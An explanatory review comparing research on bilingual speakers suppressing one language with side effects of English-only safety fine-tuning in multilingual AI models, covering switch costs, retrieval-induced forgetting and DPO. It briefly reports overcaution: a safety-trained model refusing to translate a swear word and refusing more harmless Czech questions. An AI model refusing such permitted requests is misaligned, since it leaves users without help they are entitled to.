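# Does suppressing a behavior in one language weaken related languages? Bilingual speakers and multilingual AI models compared

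## What is being compared, and what would count as a match?

A person who speaks two languages has to keep one from interfering while using the other. Many psychologists think this takes inhibition, which means actively making a word or a whole language less available so that a competing one can be used. Developers of AI language models also train models that write in dozens of languages to stop doing certain things, such as answering dangerous requests, often using examples only in English. Both can have side effects. Bilinguals sometimes struggle to find words in the language they have just held back, and a trained model sometimes gets worse at things nobody meant to change, even in languages that weren't used in the training. It is an open question whether these side effects have anything more in common, and whether they are greater in related languages.

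The human example comes from *Tracking Components of Bilingual Language Control in Speech Production* (Wolna, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2024). Polish speakers who had learned English as a second language named 55 pictures aloud in English, each shown for two seconds, and then 55 new pictures in Polish. In another session, the same people did both rounds in Polish. Comparing the sessions is meant to measure the "L2 after-effect", in which people name things more slowly or make more errors in their first language (L1) just after using their second (L2). Because the pictures in the Polish round were new, any difficulty can't be limited to words whose translations the speaker had just said.

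In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) started with a version of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 whose refusals someone else had already removed. They trained it to refuse harmful requests again, using only English examples. It then answered Czech questions in the wrong language much more often than before.

The two cases differ in what was suppressed and in the direction of the effect. The Polish speakers held back Polish, and their Polish suffered. The model was trained to suppress harmful answers, not Czech. Using a weaker language also makes speakers worse in their stronger one, whereas the model was trained in its strongest language and got worse in Czech, a weaker one.

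### What the training does

A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next piece of text. The computation depends on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. A multilingual model learns from text in many languages and uses the same weights for all of them, so something it learns from English can affect its output in Czech. Sharing weights may also make languages interfere with one another, which Chen, Marchisio and colleagues (2023) list as one of the drawbacks of multilingual models in *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting*. Some psychologists describe the bilingual mind similarly. BIA+, a theory of how bilinguals recognise words, assumes a single mental dictionary for both languages. *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing* (2025) uses this theory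 to interpret how models handle words that look alike across languages.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Safety fine-tuning uses examples meant to make the model avoid harmful output, usually by refusing the request. In the simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a request with the answer the developer wants, and each training step adjusts the model's weights to make that answer more probable. *Safety Tax* (2025) includes an example in which a model trained this way on direct refusals declines to translate an English swear word into Spanish.

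Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method behind the Czech case, uses pairs of answers to the same request, one "chosen" and one "rejected". In the data of Krasnodębska and colleagues the chosen answer is always a refusal, and the rejected one comes from a model that complies with the harmful request. Training tries to make the following quantity small:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( p(chosen) / p₀(chosen) ) − log( p(rejected) / p₀(rejected) ) ] )

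Here p is the probability of an answer under the model in training, and p₀ is its probability under a frozen copy of the model from the start of training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, which was 0.1 in these runs, controls how far the model may move from the frozen copy. The loss falls as the probability of the refusal rises relative to that of the harmful answer, compared with the frozen copy. DPO therefore trains the model against particular harmful answers, while supervised fine-tuning only raises the probability of the refusal, and other answers become less likely as a result. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) lists other methods that developers use, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, and constitutional AI, in which a model criticises its own output against written rules.

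With English-only training, that formula contains only English answers. If a change in the weights makes refusals more likely but also damages Czech, the formula doesn't measure the damage. This kind of unintended loss is a familiar problem called catastrophic forgetting. *What Causes Knowledge Loss in Multilingual Language Models?*, by Khelli, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, describes it as fine-tuning on new tasks degrading performance on earlier ones.

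In unlearning, by contrast, an engineer deliberately trains a model to lose a chosen set of facts, called the forget set, while keeping another, called the retain set. Refusal training need not remove any facts, since a model can refuse to explain something it could still explain.

### What psychologists mean by inhibition

MacLeod, in *The Concept of Inhibition in Cognition*, defines cognitive inhibition as stopping or overriding a mental process, completely or partly, whether or not the person means to. Usually the process slows down or becomes less likely, compared with a neutral baseline, rather than stopping altogether. MacLeod also objects that researchers use "inhibition" both for a measurement (people got slower) and for a theory about its cause (something held the response back), and warns against inferring the theory from the measurement. The fact that brain cells inhibit each other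 does not support the theory either, because it belongs to a different level of description. The same caution presumably applies to artificial networks, where a negative weight between two units is not evidence that the model is inhibiting a language such as Czech.

The slow Polish speaker shows why the distinction matters. Wolna and colleagues give two possible explanations for the slowness. In Green's inhibitory control model, the most prominent account, the speaker suppresses Polish in order to produce English, and the suppression takes a while to wear off. Alternatively, Polish was never suppressed, and English may still be active enough to interfere because it received extra activation during the first round. That would be interference without suppression. Interference here means that one item or skill makes another worse because the two overlap, whether or not either is actively suppressed.

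*Whither Inhibition?* proposes using the word "inhibition" only for the outcome a person is trying to reach, and no longer for a process. This would make it too easy to find a match between people and models, because a model that has learned to refuse has by definition reached the outcome. We would still not know whether anything inside the model resembles the process in people.

Published comparisons between human and machine forgetting come close to the idea. Chen and colleagues periodically wipe the layer that turns pieces of words into numbers, so that a model will adapt more easily to new languages later. They cite a 2007 study by Levy and colleagues, on inhibiting the native language while learning a second, as a human precedent for useful forgetting. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) likens unlearning to deliberate memory suppression in people, but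 the comparison does not involve languages. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) compares models that slip into the wrong language to bilinguals who switch languages mid-conversation, which is mixing languages rather than suppressing one. None of these works connects safety training with bilingual inhibition, so the connection is a hypothesis, and it will stay vague until it is clear which parts of it have to be true.

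### Five claims inside the analogy

The claim that safety training "inhibits" related languages could mean any of five things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

1. Something is actively suppressed. In a person, this means that L1 drops below its usual availability, and not merely that L2 has become stronger. In a model, it means that the ability to answer in Czech is still there and that training has added something that holds it down. If the new training simply wrote over the old ability, the claim is false. A fall in test scores fits both stories, so scores alone cannot decide it.

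2. Things that were not the target suffer. Call the language of the training examples the source language, and any effect on another language spillover. Spillover can be welcome: a model that learns in English to refuse bomb-making requests and then refuses them in Czech has improved. The claim concerns harm, and to find it researchers have to test what they did not train. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) does this for unlearning by removing one item and then testing similar ones. It compares the scores with those from just before the unlearning, and with those from before the model had studied the material at all, because a score below that earlier level means the procedure has damaged more than it set out to remove. This is the least demanding of the five claims, since ordinary catastrophic forgetting predicts it too.

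3. Closer languages suffer more. "Close" can refer to family, grammar, vocabulary or script, and these do not always go together: Serbian and Croatian are nearly the same language, but Serbian often appears in Cyrillic. Even for people the prediction is uncertain. Mickan, McQueen and Lemhöfer (2019), in *Bridging the Gap Between Second Language Acquisition Research and Memory Science*, point out that a word with the same form and meaning in both languages has no rival to suppress, while a partial match such as English "table" and Dutch "Tafel" could interfere more or less than two unrelated words. With models there is the further problem that some languages supply far more training text than others. A convincing match would show losses that grow with closeness after allowing for that.

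4. The cause is a shared, limited resource. The human candidate is general-purpose mental control, the kind that people draw on for any demanding task, though psychologists disagree about how much bilinguals rely on it. A model has no effort to run short of. Its nearest equivalent is capacity, the fixed number of weights that all its languages have to use. But sharing does not imply scarcity. Two languages could depend on the same weights in a network with plenty of room to spare, and changing those weights for one would still disturb the other. If larger models lost less under the same training, that would at least point towards a limit.

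5. The loss is one of access and can be undone. Storage means that the knowledge is still present, access that it can be brought out. For people there is a neat test, which Mickan and colleagues describe: have them relearn the words they seem to have forgotten. If the old words come back faster than new ones go in, some trace must have survived. The counterpart for a model would be a cheap repair, such as a handful of Czech examples or a small edit to its internal activity, that brings back far more than it could have taught. A cheap repair would count against erasure, though it would not by itself show that anything had been suppressed. MacLeod, for what it is worth, allows that inhibition might be permanent, so a loss that nobody can reverse would not strictly refute the analogy. It would leave very little to distinguish inhibition from deletion.

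### Four things "competence" can mean

Most of these claims involve something getting worse, which for a model can mean several things. One is losing factual knowledge, which Krasnodębska and colleagues measure with Global MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many languages. A model could do well on these in Czech without being able to write a decent Czech sentence, so fluency, meaning whether the text reads naturally and grammatically, needs its own test. To measure fluency, they gave their models 50 everyday tasks per language, such as rephrasing something or writing a polite request, and had another model grade the replies from 1 to 5. The grader gave a separate mark for whether the reply did what the task required.

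Another measure is language consistency, the share of answers written in the language of the question. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) describes how a model given an Arabic prompt may reply entirely in English, write some lines in English, or insert a few foreign words. A count of whole answers can miss those stray words. A reply in the wrong language may still be correct, so the Czech case alone does not show that the model knows less or that its Czech has deteriorated.

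A model's willingness to help is also distinct from its language ability. The model's refusal to translate the swear word doesn't show how good its Spanish is. If safety training makes a model refuse more harmless questions in Czech, its score will fall on a test that counts refusals as wrong answers, even though it may not have lost any knowledge.

Picture naming measures people's speed and errors. Of the four, fluency is the closest match, but an imperfect one, because a standard language model does about the same amount of computation for every piece of text it produces and so has no equivalent of hesitation. The closest measure in a model would be a drop in the probability it gives to the right Czech word.

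### A difference of timescale

Bilingual control works within the fraction of a second it takes to find a word. Its after-effects last for minutes; Wolna and colleagues put the L2 after-effect at five minutes or more. The speaker and their vocabulary stay essentially the same throughout, whereas fine-tuning changes the model itself. In the Czech case, training made small adjustments to the weights over three passes through 2,889 English examples. Every later conversation, in any language, starts from the altered weights until someone trains or edits them again.

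An instruction in a prompt is probably a closer machine counterpart to the L2 after-effect than fine-tuning is. If an unmodified model is told to reply only in English and then asked for Czech, any awkwardness comes from the conversation so far and disappears with it. Fine-tuning is more like attrition, the slow loss of a language that people no longer use, and *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) discusses first-language attrition alongside catastrophic forgetting. Retrieval-induced forgetting, in which people recall an item less well after repeatedly recalling its competitors, falls somewhere between the after-effect and attrition. A speaker's recovery within minutes is therefore weak evidence that a fine-tuned model could recover too, and any human parallel for lasting damage has to come from the slower kinds of loss.

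## What does holding back one language cost a bilingual speaker in the moment?

Most research on this question starts from the inhibitory control model, which Green sketched in 1986 and set out in full in 1998. Holding back one language slows a speaker by a fraction of a second per word, so researchers look for the delay by timing people while they name pictures or digits.

### Green's model, step by step

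When a Spanish–English bilingual names a picture of a cat in English, the picture calls up a concept that activates both "cat" and "gato". Something similar happens in reading, even when only one language is in use. Durlik, Szewczyk and colleagues (2016), in *Interference and Inhibition in Bilingual Language Comprehension*, give the example of a Polish speaker who reads in English that someone has baked two pies. "Pies" is also the Polish word for "dog", and that meaning becomes active too.

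The speaker selects the right word using task schemas, which are roughly plans of action such as "name this in English" and "name this in Spanish". The schemas compete for control, and a higher-level attention system favours the one that suits the speaker's goal. Each word in the mental dictionary has a language tag, and the English schema suppresses words tagged as Spanish. This happens at the lemma, the part of a dictionary entry that holds a word's meaning and grammar, before the speaker has retrieved the word's sound.

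Paap, Mason and colleagues (2019) explain in *Other Language Proficiency Predicts Unique Variance in Verbal Fluency* that a cue to speak English selects the English schema but does not yet suppress anything. Suppression starts only after the picture has appeared, the speaker has begun to plan a name, and the English and Spanish names have come into conflict. Every Spanish word is then suppressed in proportion to how active it is, so "gato" (cat) is suppressed much more than "mesa" (table). The suppression takes time to lift, and words that were suppressed more take longer to recover.

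The last two steps lead to the model's best-known prediction, that switching into a speaker's dominant language should take longer than switching into the weaker one. The dominant language is the one that is stronger at present, which is often but not always the L1. Take someone whose Spanish is stronger than their English. When they speak English, highly active Spanish words interfere and need a lot of suppression. English words are less active, so they need less suppression when the person speaks Spanish. Spanish should therefore take longer to recover when the person switches back to it.

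Other researchers questioned from the beginning whether language tags are psychologically real and whether inhibition is the general way speakers choose words. Green replied to their commentaries on the model in *Schemas, tags and inhibition* (1998).

### Working out a switch cost

In the usual experiment, participants see pictures or digits one at a time, and a cue such as a coloured frame indicates which language to use. A trial is a "switch" if its language differs from the previous trial's and a "repeat" if it is the same. The switch cost is the average time on switch trials minus the average time on repeat trials, calculated separately for each language participants switch into.

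Liu, Chaouch-Orozco and Sperlich (2026), in *Differential adaptation of bilingual language control to cognitive load*, tested 78 proficient Chinese–English bilinguals in this way. The participants also named pictures in blocks that used only one language, and in "voluntary" blocks where they could choose a language for each picture. These are their average naming times in milliseconds, from the blocks without an extra listening task that the study also used:

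| | L1 Chinese | L2 English |
|---|---|---|
| One language only | 783 | 826 |
| Cued, repeat | 939 | 828 |
| Cued, switch | 1,041 | 915 |
| Voluntary, repeat | 757 | 722 |
| Voluntary, switch | 805 | 761 |

For the cued blocks, the calculation is:

switch cost into Chinese = 1,041 − 939 = 102 ms

switch cost into English = 915 − 828 = 87 ms

The 15-millisecond difference is in the direction Green's model predicts. But people were slower overall in Chinese in these blocks, and slow responses leave more room for large differences. As a share of the time on repeat trials, the two slowdowns are almost identical, at 10.9% and 10.5%. Liu and colleagues transformed the times to correct for a long tail of slow answers, and they treat the slowdowns as symmetrical.

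### Does the stronger language pay more?

Meuter and Allport (1999) first reported that bilinguals naming digits slowed down more when switching into their stronger language than into their weaker one. Many researchers took this asymmetry as a sign of inhibition, because without inhibition one would expect the stronger language to be easier to return to.

Costa and Santesteban (2004) then found equal costs in highly proficient bilinguals. Green's model can explain this when the two languages are about equally strong. It is harder to explain why the costs were also equal when these speakers switched between their dominant language and a much weaker third one. Costa and Santesteban concluded that highly proficient bilinguals do not need inhibition, because they can consider only the words of the language they intend to speak. But other experiments found equal costs in people with one clearly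 stronger language, so the question remained unsettled. *Language Dominance and Sociolinguistic Experience Are Related to Language Control* (2021) lists five such experiments.

Gade, Declerck and colleagues (2021) pooled 73 published studies, covering 239 experimental conditions, in *Assessing the Evidence for Asymmetrical Switch Costs and Reversed Language Dominance Effects*. Switching languages reliably slowed speakers, on average by 66 milliseconds into the dominant language and 53 into the weaker one. These slowdowns varied a great deal, and the difference between them could easily be chance. The estimated difference was about 12 milliseconds, with a 95% interval from 34 milliseconds in the predicted direction (a larger slowdown into the dominant language) to 11 in the opposite direction.

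Gade and colleagues also separately analyzed experiments that gave people little or no time to prepare, where the asymmetry should be easiest to find, and still found no reliable difference. The asymmetry did not clearly depend on how evenly matched a person's languages were, which fits poorly with both Green's explanation and Costa and Santesteban's. But most of the proficiency scores were self-ratings, so this part of the analysis is weak evidence for or against either explanation.

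Durlik and colleagues tested the idea of proportional suppression in another way. They asked 69 Polish secondary-school students whether pairs of English words were related. "Cat" and "pies" are unrelated in English, but "pies" is Polish for "dog", so a Polish reader has to ignore that meaning to answer correctly. If the students did this by suppressing "dog", they should then be slow to judge a pair such as "collar" and "dog". The Polish meanings did interfere, and Durlik and colleagues concluded that the students had suppressed a whole category of related words along with the unwanted meaning. Students with weaker English should have needed more suppression, but they showed no larger effects. This may be because the students were fairly similar in ability.

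### When the stronger language becomes the slower one

When the bilinguals used one language at a time, they were 43 milliseconds faster in Chinese than in English, but in the cued blocks they were 118 milliseconds slower in Chinese, averaged over switch and repeat trials. Psychologists call this reversed language dominance, and the table shows that it was a larger effect than the switch cost.

The slowdown in the dominant language can't come only from switching, because it also appears on repeat trials, where the language is the same as on the trial before. On those trials, people named pictures in English about as fast as they had in the English-only blocks (828 milliseconds against 826), but their Chinese was 156 milliseconds slower than in the Chinese-only blocks. The usual explanation is that speakers hold back the dominant language throughout a mixed-language block to make both languages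 equally easy to reach, and hold it back too much. Researchers call this proactive control, as opposed to reactive suppression, which is triggered by a particular conflict.

The reversal in the voluntary blocks needs a different explanation. People were again faster in English, by 45 milliseconds, but they named pictures in Chinese about as fast as in the Chinese-only blocks, while their English had sped up by 94 milliseconds. Liu and colleagues argue that people tended to choose English when the English word came quickly, so the easy pictures probably lowered the average naming time in English. A reversal alone therefore doesn't prove that the stronger language was held back.

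Gade and colleagues found no reliable reversal of language dominance across their 73 studies. In mixed blocks, people were about 9 milliseconds faster in the weaker language, with an interval from 21 milliseconds faster to 3 slower. The exception was cued experiments with little preparation time, where the advantage was about 18 milliseconds and the interval excluded zero. The article reported no dominance effect there, an oversight that Gade, Declerck and colleagues acknowledged in a *Correction* (2021) after a reader pointed it out.

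Goldrick and Gollan replied more fully in 2023, in *Inhibitory control of the dominant language*. They mainly objected that we can't tell whether dominance has reversed without knowing which language was faster to begin with, and most of the 73 studies never tested people in one language at a time. They reanalysed the 41 sets of results that included such a test, and found errors in the recorded data for ten of them. Their model estimated response times in single-language blocks at 793 milliseconds for the dominant language and 832 for the other. In mixed blocks, the estimates were 911 for the dominant language and 886 for the other.

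The errors didn't matter much, but some of the statistical choices did. Goldrick and Gollan took the logarithm of the naming times, a standard way to deal with a long tail of slow responses. When they used plain milliseconds, the shift was no longer reliable. The weaker language's advantage in mixed blocks was also no longer reliable when they left out the single-language blocks. Mixing languages shrank the dominant language's lead in 78% of the result sets. The evidence for that is stronger than the evidence that the lead usually turns into a deficit.

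They also tested connected speech by having 48 students at the University of California, San Diego, read aloud paragraphs that switched often between English and Spanish. The students had typically learned Spanish first, but after years of schooling in English they were better at English. They sometimes said a word in the wrong language, such as "el" for "he", on about 2% of the words where the language changed and 0.3% of the others. Where the language changed, 83% of the students made this error at a higher rate on English words than on Spanish ones, and English had the higher rate whether the paragraph was mainly English or mainly Spanish. Elsewhere, the rate was clearly higher for English only in mainly Spanish paragraphs, where the surrounding Spanish may have contributed.

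The same students still finished the mainly English paragraphs faster, averaging 41.7 seconds against 44.5. They had more trouble keeping Spanish out of their English, but their English had not become worse in general. For an AI model, this would be called a loss of language consistency rather than fluency.

### After a longer stretch in the other language

Bilingual speakers also do worse in one language when they have just completed a whole block in the other. Goldrick and Gollan cite eight studies that found this, including Misra and colleagues (2012) and Van Assche and colleagues (2013). Wolna and colleagues later found the same effect in Polish speakers.

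Reactive suppression does not easily explain the Polish result, because it should mostly affect translations of the words just spoken, and the pictures in the Polish round were new. Perhaps small amounts of suppression build up over dozens of pictures, or people can suppress a whole language at once. Gade and colleagues suggest using block order to measure this more global inhibition, and say their results do not refute Green's general framework.

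Block order can also distort the experiments on reversed dominance. If some participants do their Chinese-only block straight after an English-only one, their Chinese will look weaker than it normally is. This may help explain why, in about a third of the result sets in the reanalysis, people were not faster in their supposedly dominant language even when they used one language at a time. Another reason may be that dominance is hard to measure. For instance, Spanish–Basque bilinguals typically name pictures faster in Basque, although other tests show that their Spanish is stronger.

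### Explanations without inhibition

Goldrick and Gollan accept that lingering activation, the alternative Wolna and colleagues raise for their Polish speakers, could also make switch costs asymmetrical. A Chinese–English bilingual may need to boost English to speak it, and some of that boost remains when they return to Chinese. Speaking Chinese needs no such boost, so the switch cost is smaller when they switch into English.

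A constant boost to the L2 might also explain reversed dominance. Declerck (2020), in *What about proactive language control?*, lists it as one of three explanations, along with inhibition of the L1 and a change in the criteria for selecting words. Goldrick and Gollan object that if speakers could boost their weaker language above their stronger one in a demanding mixed block, they should also be able to do it in an easy single-language block. People should also be able to boost rare words in their own language, and they evidently can't. These are good reasons to find the boost implausible, but Goldrick and Gollan concede that one limited to mixed blocks is logically possible. The naming times in the table seem to favour inhibition, since English was no faster on cued repeat trials than in English-only blocks. However, general slowing from the harder task could have masked a boost to English.

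Another possibility is that the other language's words do not interfere with choosing a word. Blanco-Elorrieta and Caramazza defended a theory of this kind in 2021, placing the difficulty at a later stage, when the speaker has both names ready and must decide between them. That decision delays quick answers most, and quick answers are usually in the dominant language, so that language's speed advantage shrinks. It is harder to see why the dominant language should become the slower one, because the decision would have to take longer than that language's head start.

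Costa and Santesteban's explanation can be put in terms of thresholds. Each language has a level of activation that a word must reach before the speaker can select it, and the speaker can raise the level for one language. Goldrick and Gollan point out that this may be inhibition under another name. In a network of simple connected units, the kind that psychologists use to simulate word retrieval, raising a unit's threshold by a fixed amount has the same effect as reducing its input by that amount:

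input > θ + k is the same condition as input − k > θ

Here θ is the original threshold and k is the increase. No measurement of naming times could tell the two apart.

Oppenheim and colleagues (2010) offer a different explanation, based on learning. Retrieving a word strengthens the links from its meaning to that word and weakens the links to competing words. This account is the closest of these to fine-tuning because the connections themselves change, and it overlaps with retrieval-induced forgetting. It can explain why the dominant language loses some of its lead. Goldrick and Gollan doubt that it can explain a reversal, because people use both languages equally often in most switching experiments, so the links to both should be getting practice.

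Some of the difficulty that seems to come from holding back a language in the moment may have built up over years. Paap and colleagues asked 144 bilingual students to list as many English words as they could in a minute from a given category, such as vegetables or words beginning with F. Students who rated their other language more highly produced fewer English words. Their other language may have interfered as they searched, but people who use Spanish or Chinese a lot may also have had less practice in English, which would make English words harder to retrieve at any time. The relationship also disappeared when the researchers measured English with a picture-naming test instead of self-ratings. They mention Multilink, a computer model of naming and translation that reproduces many classic results without any inhibitory connections. The switching experiments avoid the problem of past practice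 because they compare the same people under different conditions a few minutes apart.

### Returning to a language after two trials

Experiments with three languages can separate suppression from lingering activation. Goldrick and Gollan describe someone who switches between English, Turkish and German. Compare the last word in two sequences:

German – Turkish – **German**

English – Turkish – **German**

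Both sequences end with a switch from Turkish into German, so the usual delay from that switch cancels out. Only in the first sequence was the speaker using German two trials earlier. The last word should come faster there if German is still partly active from that trial, and more slowly if the speaker suppressed German when switching to Turkish.

Speakers are slower to return to a language they used two trials earlier than to switch to one they used less recently, a difference psychologists call an n-2 repetition cost. People show a similar slowdown when they switch between non-language tasks, and *Human task switching and the role of inhibitory processes*, a thesis on computer models of such switching, describes it as an accepted sign of inhibition. Declerck and colleagues reported the effect in 2015 in highly proficient bilinguals, who were not supposed to need inhibition. Gade and colleagues,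 though sceptical about the other two effects, find this evidence more convincing.

Gade and colleagues left n-2 costs out of their meta-analysis, partly because there were so few studies of them, so the usual size of these costs is less certain than that of the ordinary switch cost. N-2 costs alone also do not show that the stronger language is suppressed more, which was the distinctive part of Green's prediction.

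The evidence for brief suppression is therefore reasonably good, but the asymmetry that first made the idea popular is the least dependable part of it. Studies have firmly established that switching takes time, and fairly well established that mixing languages slows the dominant one more. Researchers dispute how often the dominant language actually becomes slower than the weaker one, and whether suppression is the reason. The size of the delay also depends on the situation, which fits the proposal in *Language control in bilinguals* (Green and Abutalebi, 2013) that speakers adapt how they control their languages to the demands of a conversation. When Liu and colleagues let people choose which language to use, switching slowed them less than half as much.

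## Does holding back a language cause lasting forgetting in people?

A word that stays hard to recall after the task that caused the difficulty has ended would be a closer human parallel to fine-tuning than a slow switch between languages. Psychologists have looked for this kind of lasting difficulty in laboratory experiments, in students who spend a semester abroad, and in people who lost their first language after being adopted as children.

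### How recalling one thing can make people forget another

Anderson, Bjork and Bjork introduced the standard procedure in 1994. People study pairs made up of a category and one of its members, such as fruit–banana. They then practise recalling some members of some categories, and after a delay, usually of at least 20 minutes, they try to recall all the pairs. The scores in this example are invented, but they show the typical pattern:

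| Pair | Type of item | What people practised | Recalled at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| fruit–banana | Practised | This pair | 75% |
| fruit–apple | Unpractised, related | Another fruit | 40% |
| furniture–table | Baseline | No furniture at all | 50% |

retrieval-induced forgetting = baseline − unpractised related = 50 − 40 = 10 percentage points

People studied "apple" and "table" equally and practised neither, so the passage of time can't explain the gap in recall between them. Recalling "banana" made "apple" harder to recall. Mickan and colleagues point out in their 2019 review that translations compete when someone names a picture, much as "banana" and "apple" compete when the cue is "fruit".

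Psychologists disagree about why this happens. On the inhibition account, when someone tries to recall "banana", "apple" also comes to mind, so they suppress it, and it is still suppressed at the final test. On the blocking account, the memory of "apple" is unchanged, but "banana" has become so strongly tied to "fruit" that it comes to mind first and interferes with recalling "apple".

One way to distinguish blocking from suppression is to change the cue at the final test, which psychologists call using an independent probe. If the cue rhymes with "apple" and is unrelated to fruit, "banana" should no longer interfere. "Apple" should then recover if it was blocked, but remain hard to recall if it was suppressed. Another way is to let people strengthen "banana" without having to search their memory for it. Mickan and colleagues cite experiments in which people read the pairs aloud and did not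 forget the related ones, which blocking does not easily explain. Anderson, Bjork and Bjork also found that people forgot common members of a category but hardly forgot uncommon ones. Uncommon members should be easy to block, but they rarely come to mind unprompted and so need little suppression.

Critics such as Raaijmakers and Jakab (2013) still doubt that inhibition is needed to explain the forgetting. Someone given a rhyme as a cue may silently run through the fruits they studied, which brings "banana" back into competition. Reading a pair aloud may also strengthen it less than recalling it does, or in a different way. So none of these tests is decisive, although the independent probe makes blocking less likely.

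It is also unclear how long the forgetting lasts. Storm, Bjork and Bjork (2012) noted that the benefits of recalling something are clearly long-term, and even grow over time compared with those of restudying it. They treated how long the accompanying forgetting lasts as a separate question.

### Does naming things in Spanish make people forget the English words?

Levy, McVeigh and colleagues (2007), in *Inhibiting Your Native Language*, applied the procedure to bilinguals. Native English speakers who were learning Spanish named pictures in one language or the other, up to ten times each. They then had to produce English words that rhymed with a cue, such as "break" for "snake". The more often they had named a picture in Spanish, the less often they produced its English name.

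The rhyme serves as the independent probe because the Spanish for "snake" doesn't rhyme with "break", so it shouldn't block the English word. The concepts had also become easier to access, which suggests that the difficulty was in retrieving the sound of the English word. People whose English was much stronger than their Spanish showed more forgetting, as one would expect if stronger words need more suppression. The Association for Psychological Science's press release, *A New Language Barrier*, presented the study as explaining why people who live abroad struggle with their native language. That claim went well beyond the experiment, which tested English immediately after the Spanish naming.

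Other researchers have not been able to reproduce the result. In *Is retrieval-induced forgetting behind the bilingual disadvantage in speech production?*, Runnqvist and Costa (2012) repeated the experiment because the original finding conflicted with earlier work. They tested several groups of Spanish–English and Spanish–Catalan bilinguals, whose second-language proficiency ranged from low to high. Naming a picture in the second language made its first-language name easier rather than harder to recall. Runnqvist and Costa suggested that recalling a word strengthens whatever it shares with its competitors and suppresses whatever differs. On this account, recalling a word should make its translation easier to recall, because the two share nearly all of their meaning. They conceded that this leaves open how bilinguals speak only one language at a time.

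The most recent attempt, by Hou, Chen and Peng (2025), in *Bilingual Language Control in Phonological Encoding*, used two languages with different scripts. Sixty-one Chinese students of English named pictures in Chinese or English, three or six times each, and left other pictures unnamed. They then saw written Chinese words and judged whether each one sounded like the Chinese name of any picture they had named. These are their average times and accuracy:

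| Earlier naming | Time to judge | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Never named | 2,490 ms | 65% |
| English, 3 times | 2,150 ms | 70% |
| English, 6 times | 2,132 ms | 68% |
| Chinese, 3 times | 2,038 ms | 84% |
| Chinese, 6 times | 2,091 ms | 88% |

Naming a picture in English sped up the later Chinese judgement by about 350 milliseconds. Accuracy also improved slightly, but that could easily be chance. When Hou and colleagues swapped the languages, naming in Chinese also sped up judgements about English words. They concluded that speakers do not suppress the sounds of the translation.

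That conclusion depends on a flawed baseline. The correct answer was "related" for pictures that people had named and "unrelated" for pictures they had not. To answer "unrelated", people had to rule out all 24 pictures they had named, which probably takes longer than finding one match. Some of the 350 milliseconds may therefore come from the type of answer rather than from naming.

Comparing three namings with six avoids this problem, because the correct answer was "related" for both. If repeated English naming suppressed the Chinese words, scores should have been lower after six namings than after three, but they were almost the same. The test may not be very sensitive, though, because naming the pictures six times in Chinese instead of three didn't reliably improve the Chinese judgements either. The reversed experiment gives better evidence that one language can help the other. In it, people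 judged the English words more accurately after naming the pictures six times in Chinese (92%) than after three times (81%). Each of these conditions contained only six pictures, so even this result needs repeating.

### Why the results might differ

Hou and colleagues consider three reasons why their result differed from that of Levy and colleagues, and none is convincing:

- **Repetition.** Levy and colleagues had people name some pictures ten times, which might be what it takes to produce inhibition. But Runnqvist and Costa also went up to ten and found a benefit.
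- **Proficiency.** The original participants were still learning Spanish, and beginners may need more inhibition. But Runnqvist and Costa found a benefit at every level they tested, including the lowest.
- **The measurement.** Levy and colleagues recorded only whether people found the right word, whereas Hou and colleagues also recorded speed. Speed is often more sensitive, but that would explain why a study missed an effect, and not why two studies found opposite ones.

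Another difference is that recognising a word's sound is easier than producing the word. People who are losing a foreign language usually struggle to produce words before they struggle to recognise them, so Hou and colleagues could have missed a difficulty that only shows up in speech. But this can't explain Runnqvist and Costa's result, because their participants had to produce the words.

Bailey, Lockary and Higby (2023), in *Cross-linguistic influence in the bilingual lexicon*, offer a more general explanation. They argue that using a word almost always activates its translation, which makes the translation easier to retrieve later. The two words compete only in some situations, and this competition can lead the speaker to suppress the translation. Both effects can happen at once, and an experiment measures only their net effect. They note that Levy and colleagues mixed the two languages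 in a single block, which should increase competition. Hou and colleagues kept the languages in separate blocks.

This is plausible, but a theory with one process that helps and another that hinders can explain either result after the fact. Bailey and colleagues say they do not intend it to make highly specific predictions. The theory also doesn't explain why Runnqvist and Costa got the opposite result from a similar procedure. For now, the claim that a few minutes of Spanish makes people forget English words rests mostly on one study, so it would be unwise to base an analogy with AI on it.

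### Forgetting a language that is still new

Forgetting is easier to induce for words in a language people have only just learned. In the first experiment of *Between-language competition as a driving force in foreign language attrition*, Mickan, McQueen and Lemhöfer (2020) taught 40 new Spanish words to 43 Dutch speakers who also knew English. The next day, 20 of them repeatedly retrieved the Dutch names for half of the pictured items, and the other 23 did the same with the English names. After a 20-minute break, everyone tried to name all 40 pictures in Spanish.

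People remembered fewer of the Spanish words whose translations they had practised, and were slower to produce the ones they did remember. They were still slower on those words a week later. A second experiment reproduced the interference. In *Electrophysiological evidence for cross-language interference in foreign-language attrition*, Mickan, McQueen and colleagues found the same slowing in 27 Dutch speakers who had learned 70 Italian words and practised the English translations of half of them, though their accuracy only tended to fall.

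These experiments improve on earlier ones, such as Isurin and McDonald's 2001 study, in which people learned Russian words and then immediately learned the Hebrew translations of some of them. They forgot more of the Russian words that they had also learned in Hebrew, but they had had no time to consolidate any of the Russian words. The Dutch participants had slept before the interference began. Each of them had also learned the practised and unpractised words equally long ago, so a lack of Spanish practice can't explain the difference.

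It is less clear whether inhibition causes the forgetting. The final test used the same pictures as the practice, so the Dutch or English name could have come to mind first and blocked the Spanish one. Nobody used an independent probe to rule this out. Green's model also predicts that weak words need little suppression, so retrieving a Dutch name should have done little harm to a much weaker Spanish word learned the day before. English slowed Spanish naming more than Dutch did, which suggests that foreign languages may compete with each other in a way that the native language does not.

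Here, using a stronger language damages a weaker one, so the direction of the harm is closer to the Czech case than it was in the Polish experiment.

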